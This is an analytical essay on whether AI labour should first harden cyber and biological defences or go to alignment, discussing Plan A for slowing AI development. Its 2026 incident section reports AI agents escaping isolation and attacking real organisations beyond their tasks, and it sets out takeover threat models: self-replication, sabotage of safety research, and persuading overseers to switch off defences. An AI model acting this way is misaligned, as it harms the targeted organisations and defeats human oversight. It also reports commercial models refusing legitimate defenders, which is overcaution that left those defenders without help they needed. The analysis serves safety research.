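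Publishing a patch can put organisations that are slow to install it in more danger for a while, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. If AIs produced ten times as many patches and organisations installed them no faster, attackers would have ten times as many of these flaws to exploit.

Organisations may not need to install every patch quickly. In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (2026), Tsarfaty and Begam found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. Microsoft links only about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 flaws disclosed since 1999 to real attacks. AIs could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first and test the patches on copies of their systems. But attackers may be selective partly because attacks take skilled work, so they could exploit more of the other flaws if attacks took less work.

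Some protections, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, don't depend on any particular patch. Maintenance also suits AI labour fairly well. Many Glasswing partners now have the model check new code before release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and flaws caught at that stage never need a patch on anyone's machine.

### Software that comes with a proof

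*Formal verification* can show, within limits, that a program has no flaws left, which searching for them one at a time can't do. Engineers write an exact specification of what the program must and must not do, then build a mathematical proof that the program meets it for every possible input. Another program checks each step of the proof. If the specification forbids one user's program from reading another's memory, no input will get around the rule. The guarantee covers only what is in the specification, and it can fail if the hardware doesn't work as expected. It also won't stop an employee from giving away a password.

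Verifying code this way takes a lot of labour. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor). Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying its roughly 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years. At the same rate, the 54 million lines in DARPA's contest would take about 124,000 person-years. Cotra's 100,000 AI workers could do only 50,000 person-years of work in six months, even if they did nothing else.

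AIs might greatly lower the cost of formally verifying software. A proof checker immediately rejects faulty proofs, including those that look convincing, which gives the AI a clear training signal. People would still have to check that the specification matches what they want, and organisations would still have to replace their old software. If time is short, it would make more sense to verify small components that many systems rely on, such as encryption code. A cheaper option is to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which automatically rule out some common flaws. Anthropic lists this among the defensive uses of models like Mythos Preview.

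### Vaccines, masks and clean air

Biological defences often take much longer to make and approve than to design. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna finalised its vaccine design about two days later. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and US regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use in December. An AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved about two days out of roughly eleven months.

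AI could also help to choose better vaccine candidates and analyse trial results, but researchers would still have to wait for volunteers' bodies to respond. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation within 100 days of recognising a threat. If developers met that target for a threat recognised on the first day of a six-month window, factories and clinics would have about 80 days left to make and deliver the doses.

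Protective equipment doesn't need most of the medical trials, but it still needs factories. In March 2020 the manufacturer 3M said it had doubled its output of respirator masks to about 1.1 billion a year, and that doubling it again would take up to twelve months. That first doubling brought yearly output to roughly one mask for every seven people in the world.

Cleaning indoor air protects against many airborne germs, including ones that nobody has identified. Filters remove germs and ultraviolet lamps can kill them, but someone has to install the equipment in each building. Detection is partly a software problem, since AI can look for unusual genetic sequences in samples from sewage or hospitals. AI can also screen for dangerous orders at companies that make DNA. But people still have to collect the samples, and screening protects much less if some suppliers refuse to do it.

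Suppose an AI designs a better mask in a week, and a factory needs nine months to make the order. If the factory ships everything at the end, the masks arrive after about 40 weeks, too late to protect anyone during a six-month window. A faster AI designer would save at most one week. If the factory spends the first four months building production lines and then ships masks steadily for five months, about a third of the order arrives in time. If the lines already exist, the whole order can arrive before the window closes.

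This is why Cotra wants people to start on stockpiles and other physical defences before AI can help much. She told 80,000 Hours that people should plan around the prediction that AI will do defensive work, but not treat it as guaranteed. Wiblin imagined an AI that designs a device and asks for 10 billion of them, but doesn't know how to run the factory. Cotra thinks robots might eventually speed up manufacturing, but they would also have to be built in time.

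Stockpiles need maintenance as well. The United States handed out masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and didn't properly replace them, so it was short of masks in 2020. AI could track expiry dates and place orders, but somebody would have to keep paying for the replacements.

### Tools for better judgement

Some weaknesses lie in how people make decisions. Governments may fail to see a threat coming, disagree about the facts, or miss an agreement that every side would accept. AI forecasters could estimate the likely results of a policy, and AI fact-checkers could rate how reliable different sources are. AI negotiators could search for deals using confidential information from each party without revealing it to the others. This might even help with treaties.

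Copying these tools takes almost no time, but people have to trust them before they'll use them, and that trust should rest on evidence. A forecaster earns trust by being right, but nobody can score a twelve-month forecast until twelve months have passed. Cotra described a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute that asks experts and skilled forecasters detailed questions about AI over the next six months, one year and five years. An AI could answer the same questions, but a six-month window would be long enough to score only the six-month forecasts.

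Two studies published in 2024 measured some effects of such tools. Costello and colleagues reported that talking with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory people believed reduced their belief in it by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Tessler and colleagues had an AI write statements meant to express a group's shared views, and participants preferred them to human mediators' statements only 56% of the time. Neither study tested whether such tools help governments make better decisions, which would matter much more for hardening.

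Some people doubt that much early AI labour should go to coordination tools, because politicians and companies would pay for them anyway. Others reply that getting the tools a few months earlier could matter a great deal if important decisions were made in those months. The second argument seems stronger for tools that governments already know how to use, since they might not start using an unfamiliar one until after those decisions. Better coordination could also do harm, for instance by helping a small group take power and keep it.

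### What fits inside a short window

Sorting defences by their slowest step shows roughly which ones AI labour could finish in six months. The table assumes no advance preparation unless otherwise noted.

| Defence | Slowest step | Likely result within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Patches for a company's own online services | Review and testing | Many finished |
| Patches for volunteer-run software | Maintainers' time | Some finished, with a large backlog |
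| Patches for servers and network appliances | Installation | Many servers protected, many appliances still exposed |
| Formally verified software | Writing specifications and replacing old code | Perhaps a few small components |
| DNA-order screening | Adoption by suppliers | Software finished, coverage incomplete |
| A new vaccine | Trials and manufacture | A design and early trials, but little protection |
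| Masks and clean air | Factories and fitting | Little, unless production lines or stocks already exist |
| Forecasting and negotiation tools | Trust | Working tools, with limited use in major decisions |

Hardening-first could therefore achieve a lot in software within six months, but much less in biology. A longer window or earlier preparation would change several rows of the table. Early AI labour is much more useful to a country that has already done the slow physical work. If a government had bought masks and paid for vaccine factories years earlier, for example, AI labour could go into improving designs and planning deliveries.

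### Giving defenders the tools first

Critics object that the same tools help attackers, who can also use a model to find flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it offers to trusted defenders, turned known flaws into working attacks in 39.5% of the tasks on one benchmark, compared with about 26% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview found a now-patched flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and built an attack that could have let someone run a convincing fake of a bank's website.

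Cotra replies that people have often used a technology to deal with problems it created. Criminals use cars, for example, but so do the police. The comparison only partly holds, because police forces had decades to adapt to cars, and she thinks the time to adapt to advanced AI may be very short.

Developers can improve the odds by giving defenders access first. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, many of them suppliers of critical infrastructure. In October it set up three levels of access for vetted users, with the fewest restrictions for groups that test systems such as power grids. OpenAI gives its cyber models to security companies that work for many customers. Those customers don't get direct access to the models, and safeguards can include identity checks, activity logs and human oversight, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted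 hands* (2026). OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidise access for front-line defenders.

Firefox is a small example of how this can work. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla patched a flaw found with GPT-5.5, and that five of the six entries aimed at Firefox were then withdrawn. Mozilla could send the patch straight to its users, but many organisations with older equipment can't deliver patches that way.

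The head start may be too short for those organisations. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Some network appliances take longer than that to receive a patch. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. Giving them access would protect more systems, but each new user adds a risk of theft or misuse.

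So far, AI seems to have helped people find flaws much more than it has helped them attack. According to Help Net Security, Rapid7 found that only 8% of the threat reports it tracked described AI playing an operational part, and people still chose the targets in the documented cases. VulnCheck found that attackers had used just two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had the strongest cyber models, because developers have restricted access to some of them.

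Early access helps less in biology. Wiblin worries that a model specialised in designing viruses might arrive before any model that understands medicine and society well enough to devise countermeasures. Even if defenders had the virus-designing model first, they couldn't vaccinate people against every virus it might produce. They could use the time to distribute masks and clean the air in buildings, which would protect people from many airborne viruses. But a head start of 6 to 12 months would be enough only if much of the equipment already existed.

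## Which failures a hardened world would survive

Even a defence that is ready in time will stop only some attackers. Hardening can make an attack less likely, limit the damage, give people more time to respond, or raise the skill an attacker needs. Offline copies of a hospital's records, for instance, may let the hospital reopen within days of an attack, though they don't keep criminals out. As the attacker becomes more capable, some of these benefits shrink and others disappear.

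### From human criminals to a superintelligence

The weakest attacker is a person using AI to do something they couldn't do alone. UK AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with an AI model's help as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Hardening helps against this attacker in all four ways. If DNA suppliers screen their orders, the person needs more skill. Monitoring sewage gives doctors an earlier warning, masks reduce infections, and some people won't try if they expect to fail. Such attackers usually have little time and money, so even patchy defences should stop many of them.

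A thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards and run as many copies as they have chips for. Better security at the developer makes theft less likely, but nobody can recall a stolen copy. The rest of the world then needs the same kinds of defences as it does against misuse, but stronger. It would probably need these stronger defences soon even without a theft. In tests by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, openly downloadable models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If that gap holds, a criminal who steals a model is about half a year ahead of one who waits for an openly downloadable one. Theft would matter more if the gap widened, which could happen if developers keep their best models to themselves.

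A misaligned AI near human level could run many copies that work together without rest, but it would still need computers to run on. UK AISI tests some of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, and success on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, Transformer reports. In December 2025 the institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep new computing power. Newer models may be better at this. Identity checks at cloud companies would raise the skill such an AI needs, and monitoring in data centres would give people more time. An AI that expected to lose an open fight might not start one, but it could stay where it was and quietly sabotage alignment research, which defences in the outside world wouldn't stop.

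A rival's misaligned successor has an easier start, because the rival has already given it data centres, money and trusted accounts. Hardening does little to make this attack less likely. It mainly limits the damage in the first days and leaves time for a response, mostly by the careful project's own AIs. Greenblatt warns in Redwood Research's essay that a small lead over rivals may not be enough if attack is much easier than defence. A lead doesn't stop a bioweapon either, so that threat needs separate preparation.

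Hardening might only delay a superintelligence, perhaps very briefly. The superintelligence could look for attacks that nobody had thought of, or persuade the people who run the defences to switch them off. It could also hide, build factories somewhere remote, and come back with weapons that no defender had prepared for. Building the factories would take time, but that would help only if people noticed and knew what to do. Supporters of alignment-first are right about this case, and no plan should count on defences alone to survive it.

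### One aligned AI among many

All of these attackers could appear even if one project aligned its own AI perfectly, and this is the best argument for hardening. Greenblatt lists the exogenous risks that a project's AIs would have to handle after a handoff:

- AIs elsewhere that turn out to be misaligned;
- hostile foreign governments;
- terrorists who misuse AI;
- confusion caused by AI that is so severe that people can no longer work out what is true;
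- dangers that have nothing to do with AI.

Good alignment research helps most directly with the first risk, because the project can publish its methods and urge others to use them. To deal with the other risks, the AIs would probably have to stay ahead of rivals in AI, industry and military strength, and build defences as well. Greenblatt adds that these risks might sometimes justify making an AI more capable than anyone can confidently align, because only a more capable AI could slow a rival down in time. Hardening eases this pressure, because a careful project would have less reason to build a successor it can't be confident is aligned if the world could survive a rival's mistake.

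Some people go further and argue that disaster is likely even if developers solve alignment. The first very capable AIs will probably follow their owners' orders, since obedience looks easier to build than good values and owners like being in charge. The first owner could order its AI to stop anyone else from building one. But if progress is gradual, the AI would have to sabotage rival projects and then watch the world for new ones. That could start a nuclear war, so the owner might not dare. In that case, more and more people would own such AIs, each aligned with its owner, until one owner ordered an AI to hide, improve itself and take over.

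As an invented example of what hardening could do about this, suppose that 20 owners each have a 2% chance per year of giving such an order. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 33% (1 − 0.98^20). If hardening defeats nine attempts in ten, the chance of a successful takeover falls to about 4% a year, but it still adds up to 33% over ten years. Hardening would therefore delay reaching that level of risk by about nine years, and people would have to use that time to limit the number of owners or to keep improving the defences.

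Critics see a contradiction in the story that whoever attacks first wins, because the first AI owner could then have won by stopping everyone else at the start. Defenders reply that this might be possible but so violent that decent owners keep putting it off, and the owner who finally acts may be the worst of them. Critics also expect each owner's AI to warn that a fight would ruin everybody, and to suggest a deal. Nuclear weapons are a partly reassuring precedent, since nine states have them and none has used one in war since 1945, but AI may spread to far more than nine owners.

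The most useful objection is that, outside biology, attack may not be much easier than defence. If defences are strong enough, the takeover at the end of the story fails. Early AI labour can strengthen defences, though it cannot change the owners' characters.

Alignment also leaves problems that no defence against attack would solve. Most alignment work aims for AIs that do what their users ask without causing a catastrophe, which is a much lower goal than acting on humanity's considered values. Many moral philosophers condemn factory farming, for example, but it continues, and an AI that did what its users asked would help run the farms. People might also lose influence gradually as companies and governments hand more work to obedient AIs. Hardening helps with these problems only where it improves how people make decisions. An optimist would add that aligned AIs could help people find the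 right answers, although people would still have to want to act on them.

### How well defences held in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations while their developers or testers were using them for other tasks. The agents ran without some of the usual safeguards, but nobody had told them to attack these targets. The incidents are therefore a rough test of how the present world copes with a misaligned AI near human level.

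The largest was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents attacked it from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). METR investigated and estimated that about 700 agents took part (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

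Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days, sooner than OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July, said that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring had caught it earlier that week, and reported no tampering with its public models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI saw suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, 11 days after the attack began. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

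OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Axios reports that an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Because people misjudged what the tool had found, more monitoring alone might not have helped.

Hugging Face also had trouble getting AI to help with its defence. The commercial models it first asked to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events refused, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company switched to an open Chinese model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Safeguards against misuse can therefore slow down defenders when they most need help, unless they have arranged access beforehand.

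*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three more break-ins, which Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 of its past test runs. In one, Claude reached login details and several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, it obtained a security company's credentials and used them to get further into that company's systems. In the third, it compromised a company's online application. The earliest incident was in April and Anthropic found all three by 24 July, so at least one went unnoticed for twelve weeks or more. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything. Claude got in without exploiting sophisticated flaws, which suggests that ordinary good security would have prevented much of this.

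The slowest response followed a breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records. The company had recorded the breach by 12 August but didn't email the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. Agency staff saw the email a day and a half later and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

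The Australian government did not itself detect the breach of its health portal, and its investigation will examine why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The portal was an outdated system, and the responsible minister has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Moving the data is a simple form of hardening that people could think of without advanced AI.

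The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It found that in 10 of 122 tests, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. The attempts failed, according to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). Scientific American reports that general network monitoring detected the activity and that a software maintainer targeted by one agent rejected its code. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then it may have been going on for up to three days.

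As far as the public record shows, Hugging Face was the only organisation that detected a break-in to its systems without the developer's help. The victims of Anthropic's agents and the Australian government found out because the developers had detailed records of what their agents had done and eventually shared them, which a thief or a hostile rival would not do.

The damage was also small partly because the agents held back. According to Forlini, a Hugging Face employee told readers of the company's report that the agent had only simulated destructive commands. A hostile AI would have no reason to hold back. OpenAI paused some of its work afterwards and calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra, who helped investigate it, also calls it that in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and thinks it might be the last one people get.

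### How quickly attackers improve

The main argument against hardening first is that defences built with one generation's help may fail against the next. To measure how fast attackers improve, UK AISI gives AIs cyber tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. An AI's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds with a set reliability, here 80%. In November 2025, the institute estimated that time horizons doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Lyptus Research, which used a similar method but a 50% success rate, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

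If the time horizon doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* months. The table shows how much it would grow while an organisation put a defence in place. The two-year delay is only an example.

| Delay | Doubling every 8 months | Every 5.7 months | Every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (patching a Windows workstation) | 1.04 times | 1.06 times | 1.07 times |
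| 87 days (median for flaws under attack) | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| One year (some network appliances) | 2.8 times | 4.3 times | 5.9 times |
| Two years (replacing an old system) | 8 times | 19 times | 34 times |

An AI that can do tasks six times as long isn't necessarily six times as dangerous, and most of these tasks have no active defender. The tasks are also becoming too easy to measure the newest models. The institute's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always succeeded at the longest tasks.

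Attackers with more money can also get more out of the same model. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens (small units of text), the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals about ten months of progress.

A newer test shows how suddenly a defence can fail. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In the spring, the institute's headline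 result was that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network in six out of ten attempts.

Nobody was defending Zero Energy during the test, and the models ran without their cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He wants organisations to fix flaws within hours, far faster than most do now.

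Supporters of hardening can fairly answer that sensible defenders would keep improving their networks as attackers improve. Defenders could have used GPT-6 Astra to find the ways into their own networks before attackers had anything similar. But keeping up this way requires each new generation of AI to be aligned well enough to trust, and to reach defenders first. A company that neglected alignment in order to build defences might soon have no AI it could trust to maintain them.

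### Defences that might outlast a generation

Some defences might last longer because they don't rely on outwitting the attacker. The proof behind formally verified software holds however clever the attacker is. A mask filters out an AI-designed virus just as well as a natural one. Nobody can log in remotely to a computer that isn't connected to anything else.

Verified software and masks protect less than they seem to. An attacker can get around a verified program, for instance by going through an unverified one beside it. Masks work only if people wear them, and they don't help against diseases that don't spread through the air.

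The 2026 incidents tested separation directly, and it did badly. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from the internet, but they got out. Anthropic told Claude that its test environment had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. The NCSC tells organisations to remove internet access from systems that don't need it and to take old systems offline if staff can't scan, patch or monitor them. That advice is still sound, but somebody has to check that the separation is real, and many services are useful only because they are online.

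The benefit of lasting defences also depends on how many weak points remain. Suppose a power company has ten, and an attacker has an independent 20% chance of getting through each. If the attacker tries them all, it gets in 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Permanently closing nine of them cuts this to 20%. But if a next-generation AI has a 90% chance of getting through any open weak point, it will still get in 90% of the time through the one that remains. Lasting defences can therefore help a great deal against criminals and AIs near human level, but they help much less against the next generation unless they cover nearly everything. The last weak point is often a person whom a persuasive AI could deceive.

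Recovery may stay useful longer than most kinds of protection, because a clean backup helps however the attacker got in. The NCSC wants organisations to keep tested backups and to be able to isolate damaged systems while critical services continue. Recovery works if the attack ends and enough people and equipment survive it. A criminal gang usually moves on or gets caught, but a misaligned successor AI with its own data centres could keep attacking and use what it learned from the first recovery to prevent a second.

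## How governance could lengthen the window

Most hardening takes time from the window, but an agreement to slow AI development would lengthen it, which would help whether alignment or hardening comes first. If 6% of Cotra's 100,000 AI workers worked on safety, they would do 3,000 person-years of work in a six-month window and 30,000 in a five-year one. A longer window would also give more time for experiments that must be run in sequence and for factories to make masks and vaccines.

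An agreement between developers would lengthen the window only if it slowed the research itself, and rivals would need a way to check that it did. If developers only agreed to delay new releases, they could keep improving their models in private, and dangerous successors would arrive no later.

### What AI labour could contribute

AI labour can probably help most with checking compliance. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors can count the chips and then find out what they are being used for. AIs could design tamper-resistant features for the chips, or monitoring devices that attach to them. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of research notes by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, also suggests having an AI read a data centre's confidential records and report only whether the data centre is complying, so that the developer could keep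 its trade secrets.

Inspectors could also check a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would record what its chips did, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen pieces to see whether the results match. If 1% of the pieces are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false one (1 − 0.99^300). This can't reveal chips that the developer never declared, so AIs would also have to search sales records and electricity use for signs of hidden data centres.

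People can judge much of this work fairly easily. One team of AIs can try to cheat a monitoring system while another tries to catch the cheating, and people can see which team wins. AIs could help draft an agreement in a similar way, by writing many versions, playing the part of a government that wants to cheat, and closing the loopholes they find. Their predictions about whether a real government would sign would be harder to trust, since nobody can check them in advance.

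Officials might also use AI advisers to decide whether to slow AI development at all, if they can tell which ones to trust. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* suggests an independent organisation that tests AIs for truthfulness. Advice about slowing AI is especially hard to trust because the company that trained the adviser may lose money if governments slow AI down, and a misaligned adviser might favour building its successor quickly. Greenblatt and Larsen list sabotaging AI regulation as something a misaligned AI might attempt, although they rank it below sabotaging safety research.

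Much of the political work would still move at human speed. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compares it to the joint planning by American and Soviet officials in the Second World War. He told Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that he imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than a single treaty signing. AIs could prepare the officials' papers and suggest compromises, but leaders would have to decide what to give up, admit foreign inspectors to their data centres, and keep enough support at home to stay in the agreement.

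### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for gaining time is Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but thinks they can slow it enough for the world to prepare.

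The two governments start with AI chips. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains that only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them. Each government can therefore send inspectors to the factories and allow sales only to licensed buyers. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would find most of the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips then go to licensed data centres that both sides can audit.

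Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, which is longer than the shortest window Cotra considers workable. Early trustworthy AI might speed up the design, but people would still have to make and install the devices. This work would therefore have to start before the window opened, as with masks and vaccine factories. The cost is small by the industry's standards. Kokotajlo's team expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

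With the chips under control, the governments limit how far AI can speed up AI research. They set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. Companies keep training models, but none may let automated research set off an intelligence explosion. The governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as top human experts.

Under the proposal in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), AI companies would also have to publish nearly all their research, including how they train their models. Outsiders could see almost anything a company's researchers can see and run the same experiments, but the models themselves and customers' data would stay secure. Governments wouldn't need to write a perfect rule in advance for every dangerous practice, because rival researchers could spot such practices and object.

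She contrasts this with METR's recent work on a public report about the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify each question to the companies by linking it to misalignment, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. This left little room to find problems nobody had thought of. For months, only a tiny group at METR could discuss all the answers, because the companies hadn't yet decided what to remove.

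Under Plan A, several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, largely because the slower pace and published research let others catch up. Kokotajlo wants to avoid a world where a few chief executives, or one president, control all the most capable AIs. A company in such a world could also give its AIs hidden loyalties, and governments might depend on those AIs without knowing about the loyalties.

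The last part of Plan A covers what happens if the agreement breaks down. By then the world might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began, so a new race would be faster than the old one. The plan would therefore let each side disable or destroy the other's new data centres. Each government could hold a switch that disables its rival's new chips. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its territory. Kokotajlo hopes this would return both sides roughly to where they started.

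During the pause, the AIs work on alignment inside data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander thinks these measures could contain AIs as capable as top experts, but not a superintelligence. He imagines the AIs doing tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work, at least three million times the 3,000 person-years in the six-month window above. Even if most of that work were wasted, alignment would be far more likely to succeed than in a race.

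Once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them control of the most dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons, and continue to run ordinary policy themselves. Alexander suggests this might happen around 2040. The outcome still depends on alignment-first work, since the plan fails if the AIs that receive those powers are secretly misaligned.

### Why the plan has a time limit

Alexander gives several reasons to end the pause within a decade or two. International agreements often collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by his count, and the last of the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. China might also use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss to build a dangerous AI in secret. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take more than a decade, though *Additional research for Plan A* notes substantial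 uncertainty about secret projects. As chips and training methods improve, a dangerous AI might eventually need only the kind of hardware a university owns, which inspectors couldn't track.

Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. That is the right rule for a project that might otherwise kill everybody, but the pressures behind the plan's goal of finishing in a decade would also make the rule hard to keep.

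He doubts that even ten years would be enough for human researchers working alone. He thinks a few years might be enough if a billion aligned human-level AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, did the research. Three months seems far too short to him, because a misaligned AI could hide its faults until it was too late, and developers might have to stop and restart training several times.

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would still be about 15% even under Plan A. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under his own Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort to reduce the risk. These figures are personal judgements, but they suggest that political will could matter more than the way AI labour is divided.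 Greenblatt nonetheless concluded that most effort should go to more modest plans, which depend mainly on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

### How the alignment roadmap divides the work

Greenblatt and Larsen wrote most of their notes, which are the scenario's alignment roadmap, for Plan C, one of these more modest plans. In Plan C, a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months and is willing to spend much of that lead on safety. The company prepares until AI makes its research labour about three times as productive. It then uses AIs for safety work while continuing to improve them. When the AIs are capable enough to take over safety research, the company stops making them generally more capable, spends most of its remaining lead on making them trustworthy, and hands over to them.

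The roadmap ranks alignment in the broad sense as the most important use of AI labour during this period and gives it the largest share. This includes work on control, tests for scheming and the security of the models. Buying time becomes a high priority as soon as AIs are good at it. The company would help governments verify agreements, show them what its AIs can do, and help stop dangerous AI from spreading. Greenblatt and Larsen also include weapons research that would help the leading project or country stay ahead, although they warn that misaligned AIs might seize the weapons.

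Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company prioritise alignment over biodefence and cyber defence, and do only the easiest and most useful hardening, because it will soon have to hand over to AIs much more capable than people. They think hardening matters more if governments agree to slow down, which would lengthen the window. Under Plan A, the world spends a small fraction of its rapidly growing wealth on defensive technology.

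Another part of the roadmap explains why they want more time. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that the speed-up in safety research, *S*, follows from the speed-up in AI research, *R*:

S = R^0.6

When AI makes labour on AI research three times as fast, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast. When it makes labour 15 times as fast, safety research goes about 5.1 times as fast, so the ratio between the two speedups grows from about 1.6 to about 3. If these figures are even roughly right, safety research at a company that lets automated research run freely will fall further behind as its AIs improve. Greenblatt and Larsen consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C.

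### Criticisms of Plan A

The most basic objection to Plan A is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, or wouldn't be nearly as powerful as Kokotajlo fears. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario implausible and thinks the two sides' intuitions differ so much that they can hardly discuss it. thezvi disagrees but accepts that anyone who shares Lee's view should oppose Plan A.

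Many critics think that neither the United States nor China would agree to Plan A. Alexander answers that China has the same fears about AI and is behind in the race, so it would gain from an enforced tie. But a tie would give the United States, which is ahead, a reason to refuse. Cotra calls total transparency "a very tall order" because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead. She expects a more limited system in which outside auditors inspect the companies. Greenblatt thinks even a partial or badly executed version of Plan A would help, as long as it included verification and strong transparency.

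Published research can't be taken back, which weakens the plan's promise of reversibility. If the deal collapsed after eight years, each side could destroy the other's new chips, but both would keep the better training methods developed in that time. A small laboratory might also find a method so efficient that it didn't need a large data centre. Supporters reply that most new methods help only when a developer has a great deal of computing power, and that the plan steers companies towards progress that depends on more chips. It is much harder to know whether they are right about methods nobody has discovered yet.

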